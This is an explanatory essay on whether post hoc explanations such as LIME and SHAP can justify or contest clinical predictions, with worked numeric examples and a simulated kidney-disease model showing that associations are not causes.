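# Can explanations of black-box models justify or contest clinical decisions? The "correlation box" critique

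## What doctors are shown, and what the critique says

Explainable artificial intelligence techniques in medicine give doctors, patients or regulators some account of how a predictive model reached its output. Hospitals use such models to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease, and many of the more accurate ones are too complex for anyone to follow. The most common remedy is a second program that takes a single prediction and lists the facts about the patient that pushed it up or down. Critics object that this list leaves the doctor with a "correlation box", the same black box with some associations attached. In their view, the list does not justify a clinical decision, give anyone grounds to contest it, or entitle a hospital to rely on the model. The phrase "correlation box" has no known author.

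A hospital doctor might open a patient's record and see a 60% risk of kidney disease. Below the figure, a bar chart headed "contributors" has its longest bar for "insulin prescription" and shorter ones for hypertension, age and smoking. The doctor has to decide whether to order more tests and what to tell the patient.

The patient, the chart and the 60% are invented, but a similar model has been built. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients from causal rules they had written, trained a model to diagnose kidney disease from those four features, and tested it on 100,000 more simulated patients. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the model scored the sick one higher about 80% of the time. Its percentages were also well calibrated, so roughly 60 in 100 patients with a score of 60% have the disease. Of the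 four features, insulin prescription had the strongest association with the disease, but in the simulation insulin has no effect on the kidneys. It predicts kidney disease because diabetes leads to both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease, and diabetes was not among the model's inputs.

The kidney model is a *black-box model*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from the patient's data to the 60%. The cause here is complexity, but secrecy can have the same effect. As the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin noted in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a proprietary formula is a black box to everyone outside the company.

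The bar chart is a *post hoc explanation*. Separate software produces it for a model that has already finished training, and it plays no part in computing the 60%. It is also a *local* explanation, since it concerns this one patient. A *global* explanation covers the model's behavior across all patients, and Carriero and colleagues obtained one by plotting thousands of local explanations together. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could run it on a vendor's product without ever seeing the code. The two best-known methods of this kind are LIME and SHAP. (Carriero and colleagues used a variant of SHAP that exploits the structure of their particular type of model; the general version does not need to.)

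An *interpretable model* would make the second program unnecessary. It might be a scoring rule that assigns points for hypertension or an insulin prescription, which the doctor could add up by hand. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) write in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that an interpretable model's explanation is the function that produced the output, whereas a post hoc explanation comes from another function fitted to the outputs of the black box, which still makes the prediction. The boundary is not sharp, because a regression with hundreds of features can also be hard to understand, and a model that is clear to a statistician may be opaque to a nurse.

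### The argument

Critics have come at the problem from several directions, and few of them set out every step. Written in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A justified, contestable and legitimate clinical decision needs reasons that bear on this patient's condition or treatment and that other people can check.
2. A local, model-agnostic explanation reports associations between features and the model's output for patients close to this one.
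3. Such associations, even when the report of them is accurate, are not reasons of that kind.
4. So the explanation does not by itself supply justification, contestability or legitimacy.

Suppose the 60% leads the doctor to postpone a scan because the contrast dye can harm weak kidneys. The decision is *justified* if the doctor can give the patient good reasons for it. It is *contestable* if the patient can object on relevant grounds ("my kidney tests last month were normal") with a real chance of changing the decision. A patient who accepts the doctor's reasoning might still question the decision's *legitimacy* by asking who agreed that this software should influence anyone's care.

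Step 1 is a moral premise as much as a medical one. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "political response" to doubts about explainability, which starts from the idea that institutions owe people reasons for decisions affecting their vital interests. Decisions about kidney disease surely qualify. Some philosophers and physicians reject the premise and hold that a good record in testing is reason enough to act on a prediction, even if no one can explain it in the individual case.

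The claim in step 2 is about what the chart describes, which is the model. Rudin made the point early, warning that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works and not to how the world works. A study of Alzheimer's disease gives a feel for the difference. As Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, recounts, Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four stages of dementia, and each was right more than 82% of the time. They then applied LIME to all three. The brain regions that LIME highlighted overlapped in part, but each network also had regions of its own. If the highlights were simply facts about dementia, they should not depend on which network had processed the scan. (The result leaves open whether the networks really relied on different regions or LIME misreported them.)

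The critique depends mostly on step 3. The chart shows the doctor that the insulin prescription raised the model's score for this patient. It would be a bad mistake to conclude that insulin is damaging the patient's kidneys. Carriero and colleagues point out that stopping the drug would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make the patient worse. A sensible doctor would reason that insulin suggests diabetes, and diabetes damages kidneys, so a kidney test is worth ordering. That is a proper reason, and a colleague could check it, but it comes from the doctor's training, because nothing on the screen mentions diabetes. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes the general distinction between an explanation, which describes how a judgment came about, and a justification, which shows why it is a good judgment.

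Defenders of these tools can reply that prompting the doctor is already useful. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) contrast health records with images. A single pixel has no meaning, so a doctor shown a highlighted patch of an X-ray has to guess what the model picked up there. But a doctor knows what an entry such as body mass index or blood glucose means, and seeing it flagged may help them judge whether the output is sensible. This seems right about the kidney chart, and it is compatible with step 4, which depends on the words "by itself".

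Step 3 also applies beyond post hoc explanations. Carriero and colleagues stress that their conclusion holds for fully transparent models too, if they learned statistical associations from data. A scoring rule that gave points for an insulin prescription would be easy to read, but the points would not mean that insulin causes kidney disease. Replacing the black box with an interpretable model therefore addresses the objection about opacity but not the one in step 3.

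A separate charge is that the chart often misdescribes the model. Rudin argued that a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and the hospital would no longer need the original. This is a good argument about explanations of the whole model, but it is weaker against a local explanation, which could be accurate about patients like this one while leaving out everything the model does elsewhere. Babic and colleagues add that explanations can be unstable. A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels of an image, can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. Both complaints concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model relies on. Better software might fix that, but it would not answer step 3, which already assumes the explanation is accurate.

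### Useless, or just not enough?

Some critics conclude from this that post hoc explanations are useless or harmful for clinical decisions, while others conclude only that these explanations are insufficient alone and may still be useful alongside other things.

Babic and colleagues lean towards the strong reading. They call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and coin the term "ersatz understanding" for users' false impression that they have understood the model. A doctor with this impression may be more confident than one who knows that the model is opaque. Babic and colleagues allow exceptions, such as researchers who use the explanations to generate hypotheses for testing. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) takes a harder line, arguing that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of providing contestability because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output.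 This goes too far as it stands. SHAP's numbers add up exactly to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction, which is a formal relationship to the output, though they don't show how the model computed it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the most technical version of the critique in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They prove that, for sufficiently complex models, several popular explanation methods don't usefully narrow down what the model could be for someone who already knows its prediction. If the kidney model is that complex, the chart falls short even of step 2. But they also show that explanations become informative again if the developer can vouch that the model is simple enough, or that the explanation holds for a whole region of similar patients.

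The modest reading has much wider support. A typical statement, from the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, is that SHAP and LIME can provide localized information about predictions but do not "by themselves" establish biological mechanisms or causes. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue that whether an explanation is enough depends on the task. A feature attribution, a number for how much each feature moved the prediction, may be enough when a doctor only wants to communicate a risk. Justifying an intervention requires an account of the mechanism or of what would happen if something were different. On their view, the kidney chart could help the doctor tell the patient what went into the 60%, but it could not support a change of medication.

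Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, also accept that they are in general not evidence about causal effects. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue that an explanation can contribute evidence towards justifying the clinician's own decision, especially when combined with information about who designed the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. Their argument does not depend on the explanation justifying the black box's output.

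The four-step argument supports only the modest reading. Its premises don't establish whether doctors do better or worse with the chart than without it, so the strong conclusion requires further evidence about faithfulness and how clinicians behave. Still, if the modest conclusion is right, a hospital that bought the kidney model could not answer a patient's objection by pointing to the bar chart, and a regulator would not secure any of the things listed in step 1 by requiring such a chart.

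### From demand to dispute

Calls for explainable AI came before the criticism of explanation methods. By 2017, as Hatherley and colleagues recount, some experts were already recommending a ban on black-box systems in high-stakes settings. The underlying worry, which Shortliffe and Sepúlveda discussed for clinical software in 2018, was how a doctor could be justified in accepting a recommendation whose basis nobody can inspect. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed explicability as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. DARPA, the United States' military research agency, made explainable AI a research goal so that users could understand the systems and trust them appropriately. The explanation methods LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) looked like a way to meet the demand without giving up the accuracy of complex models.

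Rudin argued in 2019 for keeping the demand for explanations but dropping black-box models, at least for high-stakes decisions. The philosopher Alex London argued the same year that the demand was misplaced. Medicine relies on many treatments whose mechanisms are unknown, and London thought accuracy should come before explanation. Babic and colleagues published their warning in *Science* in July 2021, when, by their account, academics, governments and civil society groups were nearing a consensus in favor of explainable AI. That November, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods were unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation, which means testing a model on patients whose data were not used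 to build it, and cautioned against requiring explainability.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, classified 34 publications from 25 journals as for or against the necessity of explainability. They found no consensus and no shift towards either side over six years. Their search ended in May 2024, and their tally counts every paper equally. It also concerns whether explainability is *necessary*, so a paper marked "against" could still describe a bar chart as helpful.

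Recent exchanges are narrower, and both sides have made concessions. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues considered seven standing criticisms and conceded something to nearly all of them, but denied that any was decisive. Hatherley and colleagues now reject the "silver bullet" thesis, that a single fix could solve the black-box problem, and defend post hoc explanations as one tool among several. The critics Babic, Cohen and Savulescu have moved from warning about explanations to proposing a replacement. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), they argue that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and someone can give an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms of using it.

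Pathologists increasingly work with AI readings of tissue slides. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) take what they call a middle position on whether such tools must be explainable. They argue that explainability is not always strictly required but contributes strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high. They also cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalizability as essential for adopting AI-based biomarkers, and explainability as recommended.

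## How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction, and how true they are to the model

Step 2 of the argument describes the bar chart as a report of associations between features and the model's output, for patients close to this one. That is roughly right for LIME, but SHAP compares the patient with a reference group whose members may not be close at all. Both tools find associations by running the model repeatedly on altered records and measuring how the output changes, not by analysing hospital data. Depending on the details of these methods, two charts for the same patient can differ a good deal without either being wrong.

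### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with a picture of a doctor looking at a prediction of flu. The software lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor, who knows what flu looks like, can then decide whether to believe the prediction. To produce such a list for one patient, LIME goes through four steps:

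1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some of the features changed or switched off.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real patient.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted outputs, usually a linear one with only a handful of features. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

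In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the patient, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the same copy written as ones (feature kept) and zeros (feature switched off). $D$ measures how far the copy is from the patient, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to rule out any explanation with more than a chosen number of features. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on their laptop.

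A model with two yes-or-no features is small enough to explain by hand. Suppose that it computes

risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × insulin + 0.10 × hypertension + 0.20 × insulin × hypertension

where each feature is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. (These numbers are invented too.) The last term is an interaction, which means that the two features together raise the risk by more than the sum of what each does alone. A patient with neither scores 10%, one with only hypertension 20%, one with only an insulin prescription 30%, and our patient, who has both, 60%.

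Only four records are possible, so a LIME-style fit can use them all. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear formula has a coefficient of 0.30 for insulin and 0.20 for hypertension. If records closer to the real patient count more, with a weight of 1 for the patient, 0.25 for a copy with one changed feature and 0.0625 for the copy with two, the coefficients rise to 0.36 and 0.26. (These weights come from the formula above with $D^2$ equal to the number of changed features and $\sigma^2$ at about 0.72.) The weighted fit is better near the patient, whose risk it estimates at 59.2%, compared with 55% for the equal-weight fit. It is worse far away, and gives a patient with neither feature a risk of −2.8%. As the weighting narrows further, the coefficients approach 0.40 and 0.30, which are the drops in risk from switching off insulin alone and hypertension alone.

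So the user has to choose a neighborhood, and the bars depend on that choice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that a poor choice may capture noise instead of the model's behavior. It also notes that LIME's numbers need not sum to any particular value. In the example, 0.36 and 0.26 add up to 0.62, but the gap between this patient and one with neither feature is 0.50.

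### SHAP

SHAP's numbers do add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. The software starts from a reference prediction and gives the model the patient's features one at a time, noting how much each addition changes the output. The size of the change can depend on which features are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

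$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s share, and $S$ is a set of features already added. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

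In the two-feature model, a reference patient with neither feature has a risk of 10%. Adding insulin first raises the risk to 30%, and adding hypertension then raises it to 60%, so insulin gets 0.20 and hypertension 0.30. In the other order, hypertension gets 0.10 and insulin 0.40. The averages are 0.30 for insulin and 0.20 for hypertension, which add up to the full rise of 0.50.

If we instead compare the same patient with someone who has hypertension but no insulin prescription, and therefore a 20% risk, hypertension gets 0 because both people have it. Insulin gets the entire difference of 0.40.

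In practice the software usually compares the patient with a sample of real patients, called the background set, rather than a single reference patient, and averages the results. If half of the background set has only hypertension and the other half has neither feature, the starting point is 15%, insulin gets 0.35 and hypertension gets 0.10. Two hospitals could therefore see different bars for the same model and the same patient, because one of them treats more people with hypertension.

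Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only division of its kind that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a feature marked as absent must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that a LIME-style fit gives Shapley values with one particular set of weights, and they criticized LIME's own weights as heuristic. This is a real advantage for SHAP, but the theorem guarantees a unique answer only after somebody has chosen which reference to use.

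The possible answers for our patient look like this:

| What the number measures | Insulin | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a patient who has neither feature | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SHAP, compared with a patient who has only hypertension | 0.40 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with an even mix of those two | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Linear fit, all four records count equally | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Linear fit, closer records count more | 0.36 | 0.26 |
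| Drop in risk if this feature alone is switched off | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Every row is correct, with no sampling error or bug. A chart headed "contributors" could show any of them, and the doctor couldn't tell which. The second row is the most dangerous. A doctor who sees no bar for hypertension will probably think the model ignored this patient's blood pressure, but the score would halve if the patient didn't have hypertension. The zero means only that the comparison patient has hypertension too. It is a sensible answer to "why does this patient score higher than our other patients with hypertension?", but the doctor would have to know that this was the question.

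Step 2 therefore needs a small amendment, because the explanation shows how the model's output responds to changes in the features, relative to a neighborhood or reference group that somebody chose. Naming the comparison group in a line under the chart would remove much of the confusion.

### Features that go together

Both methods need the model's output with some features absent, but most models cannot run with gaps in the record, so the software has to fill them. SHAP's original definition uses the model's average output over patients who match this one on the features added so far. This average is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee allow a shortcut that draws the missing values as if the features were independent. Patel (2026) reports in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the usual software takes this shortcut by default.

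When features are correlated, the original definition and the shortcut can give different results. Suppose that a different model ignores insulin and predicts a risk of 50% for anyone with hypertension and 10% for everyone else, and that half of the hospital's patients have both hypertension and an insulin prescription while the other half have neither. The average risk is 30%. For a patient with both, the shortcut gives hypertension the full 0.20 and insulin nothing, which accurately reflects what the model uses. The original definition gives each feature 0.10, even though the model ignores insulin, because in this hospital the prescription predicts the model's output as well as hypertension does.

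The shortcut looks better here, but it works by running the model on patients with an insulin prescription and no hypertension, and this hospital has no such patients. Patel reports that Chen and colleagues described this as a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data", with neither right for every purpose. A doctor who wants to know what the model relies on should presumably prefer an explanation that is true to the model. But that explanation partly describes what the model predicts for patients who do not exist, and nobody has tested whether those predictions are sensible.

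LIME has the same problem. If a record stores a person's occupation as a row of yes-or-no columns, LIME can generate people with two occupations or none, and a hospital's version might generate patients with two blood groups. Slack and colleagues, whom Patel also cites, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit a model's behavior on such unrealistic records to hide its bias behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

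An explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's outputs and still attribute them to the wrong features. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* discusses COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

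### Reruns and rival methods

With four features, as in the kidney model, the software can calculate SHAP exactly. But the number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so for larger models the general version of SHAP relies on random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much the sampling matters by explaining the same case from the same model five times, each time with a new sample of 100 reference cases. One of their four datasets came from 392 people in a diabetes study, and the others concerned income and credit.

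Hwang and colleagues open with a loan application that a model rejects with high confidence. In one run of the explanation method, the three most important factors are the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the next, they are savings, the state of the checking account and credit history, although the model, applicant and rejection are the same. The researchers found substantial disagreement between runs across datasets and types of model, even when predictions were confident. Smarter sampling did not eliminate it. Replacing the sampled reference cases with a few cluster averages made the runs agree more. But the resulting explanations could be far from those based on the full data, so stability alone is poor evidence of accuracy.

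Hwang and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues got more stable results by raising the number of reference cases from 100 to 1,000, though this took more computation. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations instead of showing the doctor just one. A hospital could also use the same reference patients every time. Reruns would then agree more closely, but the chart would still depend on which patients were chosen.

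*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation adds uncertainty to any already in the model. In Patel's comparison, which used US census data and a model that predicts income, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than SHAP. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* adds that LIME is least stable where data are sparse or where a patient is close to the model's cut-off. This is a problem because doctors are most likely to want help with unusual patients and borderline scores.

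Patel's main experiment is more encouraging. Patel left the income model unchanged but replaced each person's exact age with the middle of an age band, much as a hospital might record ages in groups. SHAP's number for age shifted by more than random noise in all six versions of the experiment. For 45% to 94% of the 120 people, depending on the version, the shift was large even though the predicted class stayed the same. Some shift is appropriate, because the model was given a different age. But the order of the features barely changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. If medical models behave similarly, coarser records would change the size of SHAP's numbers more than the order of the features. This doesn't contradict the results of Hwang and colleagues, who changed the reference cases rather than the coding of one feature.

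A doctor might also get a different list by switching methods. Among the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work.

A large diabetes study appears to provide medical evidence that explanation methods disagree. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) trained a model on merged records and compared how SHAP, LIME and permutation importance ranked its 12 features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among all the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Their introduction gives a maximum rank correlation of 0.1086 between methods, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

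That figure conflicts with the paper's results section, which reports correlations of 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, 0.15 between LIME and permutation importance, and −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance. The scores printed for each feature give yet another value for SHAP and LIME, about 0.12. All of these are low, but with only 12 features a correlation has to exceed 0.576 to be distinguishable from chance. The study therefore fails to show that the methods agree, but this doesn't prove that they disagree. And since permutation importance is a global measure, there was little reason to expect it to match explanations of individual predictions.

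The blood test HbA1c, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, ranked first under LIME and fifth under SHAP, but its permutation importance was near zero. About 72% of the records came from a telephone survey that involved no blood tests, and Kishore and Navaneethan had filled the gaps with a single typical value. Shuffling a column of mostly identical values changes very little. The near-zero score therefore correctly reflects how little the model's overall accuracy depended on HbA1c in this dataset, but it does not show that HbA1c is unimportant in diabetes.

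High blood pressure ranked first under SHAP, eighth under LIME and twelfth under permutation importance. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the low ranking under LIME to its linear formula, which they say cannot capture interactions between features. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because the linear fits in the two-feature example included part of the interaction in insulin's weight. They gave insulin 0.30 and 0.36, although it adds only 0.20 on its own.

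### How faithful are the explanations?

When the lists differ, researchers need an independent check on what the model relies on to tell which list is wrong.

Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, pooled 67 studies of AI in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology. They write that LIME and SHAP achieve "only 30–40% fidelity" to the model's behavior, and that post hoc explanations misrepresent its reasoning in 55% to 68% of cases. The calculation behind these figures does not show that most explanations are false. They describe masking the parts of an image that the explanation marks as important, recording how much the model's output changes, and correlating the importance scores with those changes. The pooled correlations were 0.81 for LIME, 0.38 for SHAP and 0.54 for Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using signals from inside a neural network.

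The "30–40%" thus fits only SHAP, and LIME's figure is twice as high. A correlation of 0.38 also does not mean that 38% of explanations are right. Singh and colleagues describe no count of correct and incorrect explanations that could support the claim about 55% to 68% of cases. The results also varied so much between studies that a pooled average has little meaning. Some of SHAP's low score may arise because the masking check measures what happens when part of the image is removed, similar to the last row of the table above, and SHAP is not designed to answer that question.

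Their results on noise are easier to interpret. After they added 10% random noise to the images, SHAP's new rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with the original ones in radiology but only 0.42 in ophthalmology. This supports Babic and colleagues' complaint about instability, at least for images of the eye. Adebayo and colleagues also found, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge, that some methods of highlighting images produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

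Average fidelity can also hide differences between groups of patients. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity as the agreement between the black box's output and the output of the simple model that explains it, and compared it across groups in four datasets. The most striking result was a shortfall of 21 percentage points for the worst-served group. It is weak evidence about hospitals, because it comes from LIME explanations of predictions about which law students would pass the bar exam, with the students grouped by race.

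The one medical dataset that Balagopalan and colleagues used covered 21,139 intensive-care patients, and the models predicted which of them would die there. For the sex with the less faithful LIME explanations, agreement with the model was only 0.4 to 0.8 points below the overall average. On a measure of how well the explanations reproduced the model's ranking of patients, the gap between the sexes was 1.7 to 3.0 points. A small decision tree, used as a global explanation of one of the models, had a gap of 8.1 points on the same measure. They also found that gaps tend to widen when LIME or SHAP uses fewer features, as designers do to keep charts readable. Retraining the explanations to serve the groups more equally helped in some datasets but did not close the gaps.

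With all the features included, SHAP's gaps were exactly zero. They would be for any patient, because SHAP's numbers add up to the prediction by construction. This measure of fidelity checks only the sum of the bars, so a chart that divided the 0.50 between insulin and hypertension in some absurd way would also pass if the total was right.

### Does an approximation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues, independently of these measurements, that a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere and that users generally cannot tell where. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. Babic and colleagues stress that the explanation a doctor gets may be neither the actual reason for the prediction nor causally related to it.

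When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they asked only that it be faithful for cases close to the patient's. SHAP's explanation adds up exactly to the model's prediction for the patient in question. In the example, the reference risk of 0.10 plus bars of 0.30 and 0.20 gives 0.60.

An explanation that is exact for this patient can still be wrong about a similar one. Suppose the doctor wonders what the score would be without the hypertension, and subtracts that bar. The result is 0.40, but the model's actual output for a patient with insulin alone is 0.30. The explanation is therefore off by ten percentage points for someone who differs in a single feature. With LIME and the closeness weights, the same subtraction gives about 0.33, which is much closer. The argument proves that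 there is an error somewhere, but how large it is and how soon the doctor meets it depend on the method and the model.

Rudin's 90% argument is too hasty. Doctors make good use of tests that are wrong one time in ten, because they know the error rate and have other evidence to consider. But a LIME or SHAP bar chart usually comes without a stated error rate. Rudin still seems right to make the milder suggestion that many of these explanations would be less misleading if they were called "summaries of predictions".

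Hatherley and colleagues reply that critics are using the wrong standard. They argue that an explanation does not need to replicate the model's reasoning if it gives users a functional understanding of the model, such as the ability to predict how its outputs will change when the inputs change. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post hoc explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. A doctor with this ability has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its output. They also quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from idealized models and simulations that are literally false. They add that human experts often cannot report how they reached their judgments, yet people rely on their explanations.

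This is a good answer to the claim that approximations are worthless, but it doesn't cover every approximation equally well. Functional understanding means getting what-if questions right, and in the example a LIME fit with a narrow neighborhood did that better than SHAP. With the hypertension-only reference, SHAP would lead the doctor to expect no change from removing the hypertension, when the risk would fall by 30 points. Letting users ask for the model's output on varied inputs, as Babic and colleagues suggest, is a more direct way to gain this understanding. A doctor who could untick "hypertension" and watch the score fall to 30% would have the right answer without any approximation.

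### A faithful account of a reliable model

If developers solved all of these problems, the chart would report exactly what the model relies on, and would do so the same way every time. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) ask what a scientist could then conclude about the world. They call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it matches the model. A faithful explanation of a reliable model may still not reveal how the phenomenon itself works.

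Oh and Jin argue that the inference fails even if both relationships are perfect. Researchers assess reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by examining the model. Neither check involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes, so researchers can keep improving both reliability and faithfulness without learning whether the model works the same way. In the simulated kidney data, a perfectly faithful chart would still give insulin a long bar, because the model relies on it. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be reason enough to believe a prediction. They also allow that an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, as long as scientists bring in other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment.

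Oh and Jin's argument does not refute the defense by Hatherley and colleagues. They use "functional understanding" to mean knowing what something does without knowing how it does it, and they think model-agnostic methods are well suited to providing it. But this is understanding of the model, and a doctor who gains it may learn nothing new about the patient's kidneys.

The distinction also complicates the common practice of testing explanations by whether they agree with experts. A radiologist might check that the highlighted part of a scan contains the tumor. Oh and Jin point out that a match confirms the explanation only if we assume that the model itself has detected the tumor. If the highlight falls somewhere else, the explanation may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the model relies on the wrong part of the scan. A hospital would most want to know about the second case, but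 a test based on agreement with experts would count it as a failure of the explanation.

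## Why an association with a prediction is not a cause of disease

Suppose the vendor fixes every problem with faithfulness, so that the bar chart beside the 60% reports exactly what the kidney model relies on. The longest bar still belongs to the insulin prescription, and a doctor could take that bar as the answer to any of three questions:

- What changes the model's output? If someone deleted the insulin entry from the record, how far would the 60% fall?
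- What goes with the disease in the data? Do patients with an insulin prescription have kidney disease more often than patients without one?
- What causes the disease, or would change it if treated? Would starting or stopping insulin do anything to this patient's kidneys?

In symbols, these questions concern three different quantities:

$$\underbrace{E\bigl[f(x_i,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]}_{\text{model}}\qquad \underbrace{E\bigl[D\mid X_i=x_i\bigr]}_{\text{data}}\qquad \underbrace{E\bigl[D\mid do(\tilde X_i=x_i)\bigr]}_{\text{disease}}$$

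Here $f$ is the model, $D$ is 1 for patients with kidney disease and 0 for everyone else, $X_i$ is the insulin entry in the record, and $X_{\text{rest}}$ is the rest of the record. The word *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets a value instead of observing it. The tilde marks the insulin the patient really takes, as opposed to the entry.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the tilde in this way to distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into an algorithm, which can be changed without changing the person. They treat these inputs as causes of the output, but only inside the computer. Outside it, they note, the predicted condition may cause the features.

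The usual terminology makes it easy to mistake an association for a cause. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses "interventional" for the numbers from SHAP's shortcut, which treats features as independent. It uses "observational" for numbers that reflect the correlations in the data. In a hospital, an intervention is a treatment, but here it means entering a different value into the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers always name the version they computed. A hospital should probably add that neither version estimates the effect of treating the patient.

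### A simulation with known causes

With real patients it is hard to check whether the bars match the causes, because nobody knows all the causes. Carriero and colleagues got around this by writing the causes themselves. Their diagram has three parts, and every arrow stands for an effect that raises the risk of whatever it points to:

- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease, with both age and kidney disease → hospital admission
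- diabetes → kidney disease, and diabetes → insulin prescription

Diabetes was not among the model's four features, and all the patients in its data were in hospital. Carriero and colleagues trained the model with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They calculated SHAP values for all 20,000 patients in the development data, using a random sample of 5,000 of them as the reference.

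| Feature | Effect on the model's output | Association with kidney disease in these data | Effect on kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | Raises it | Strongest of the four | None |
| Hypertension | Raises it | Positive | Raises the risk |
| Smoking | Smallest of the four | Positive, through hypertension | Raises the risk, through hypertension |
| Higher age | Lowers it | Negative | Raises the risk |

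A doctor could safely read only the hypertension bar as showing a cause, and nothing in the chart distinguishes it from the other bars.

Smoking came last because it damages the kidneys in this simulation only by raising blood pressure. Statisticians call this *mediation*. Once the model has the patient's blood pressure, smoking status adds little or nothing to the prediction. The short bar correctly shows how little the model relied on smoking status, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that smoking is harmless to the kidneys.

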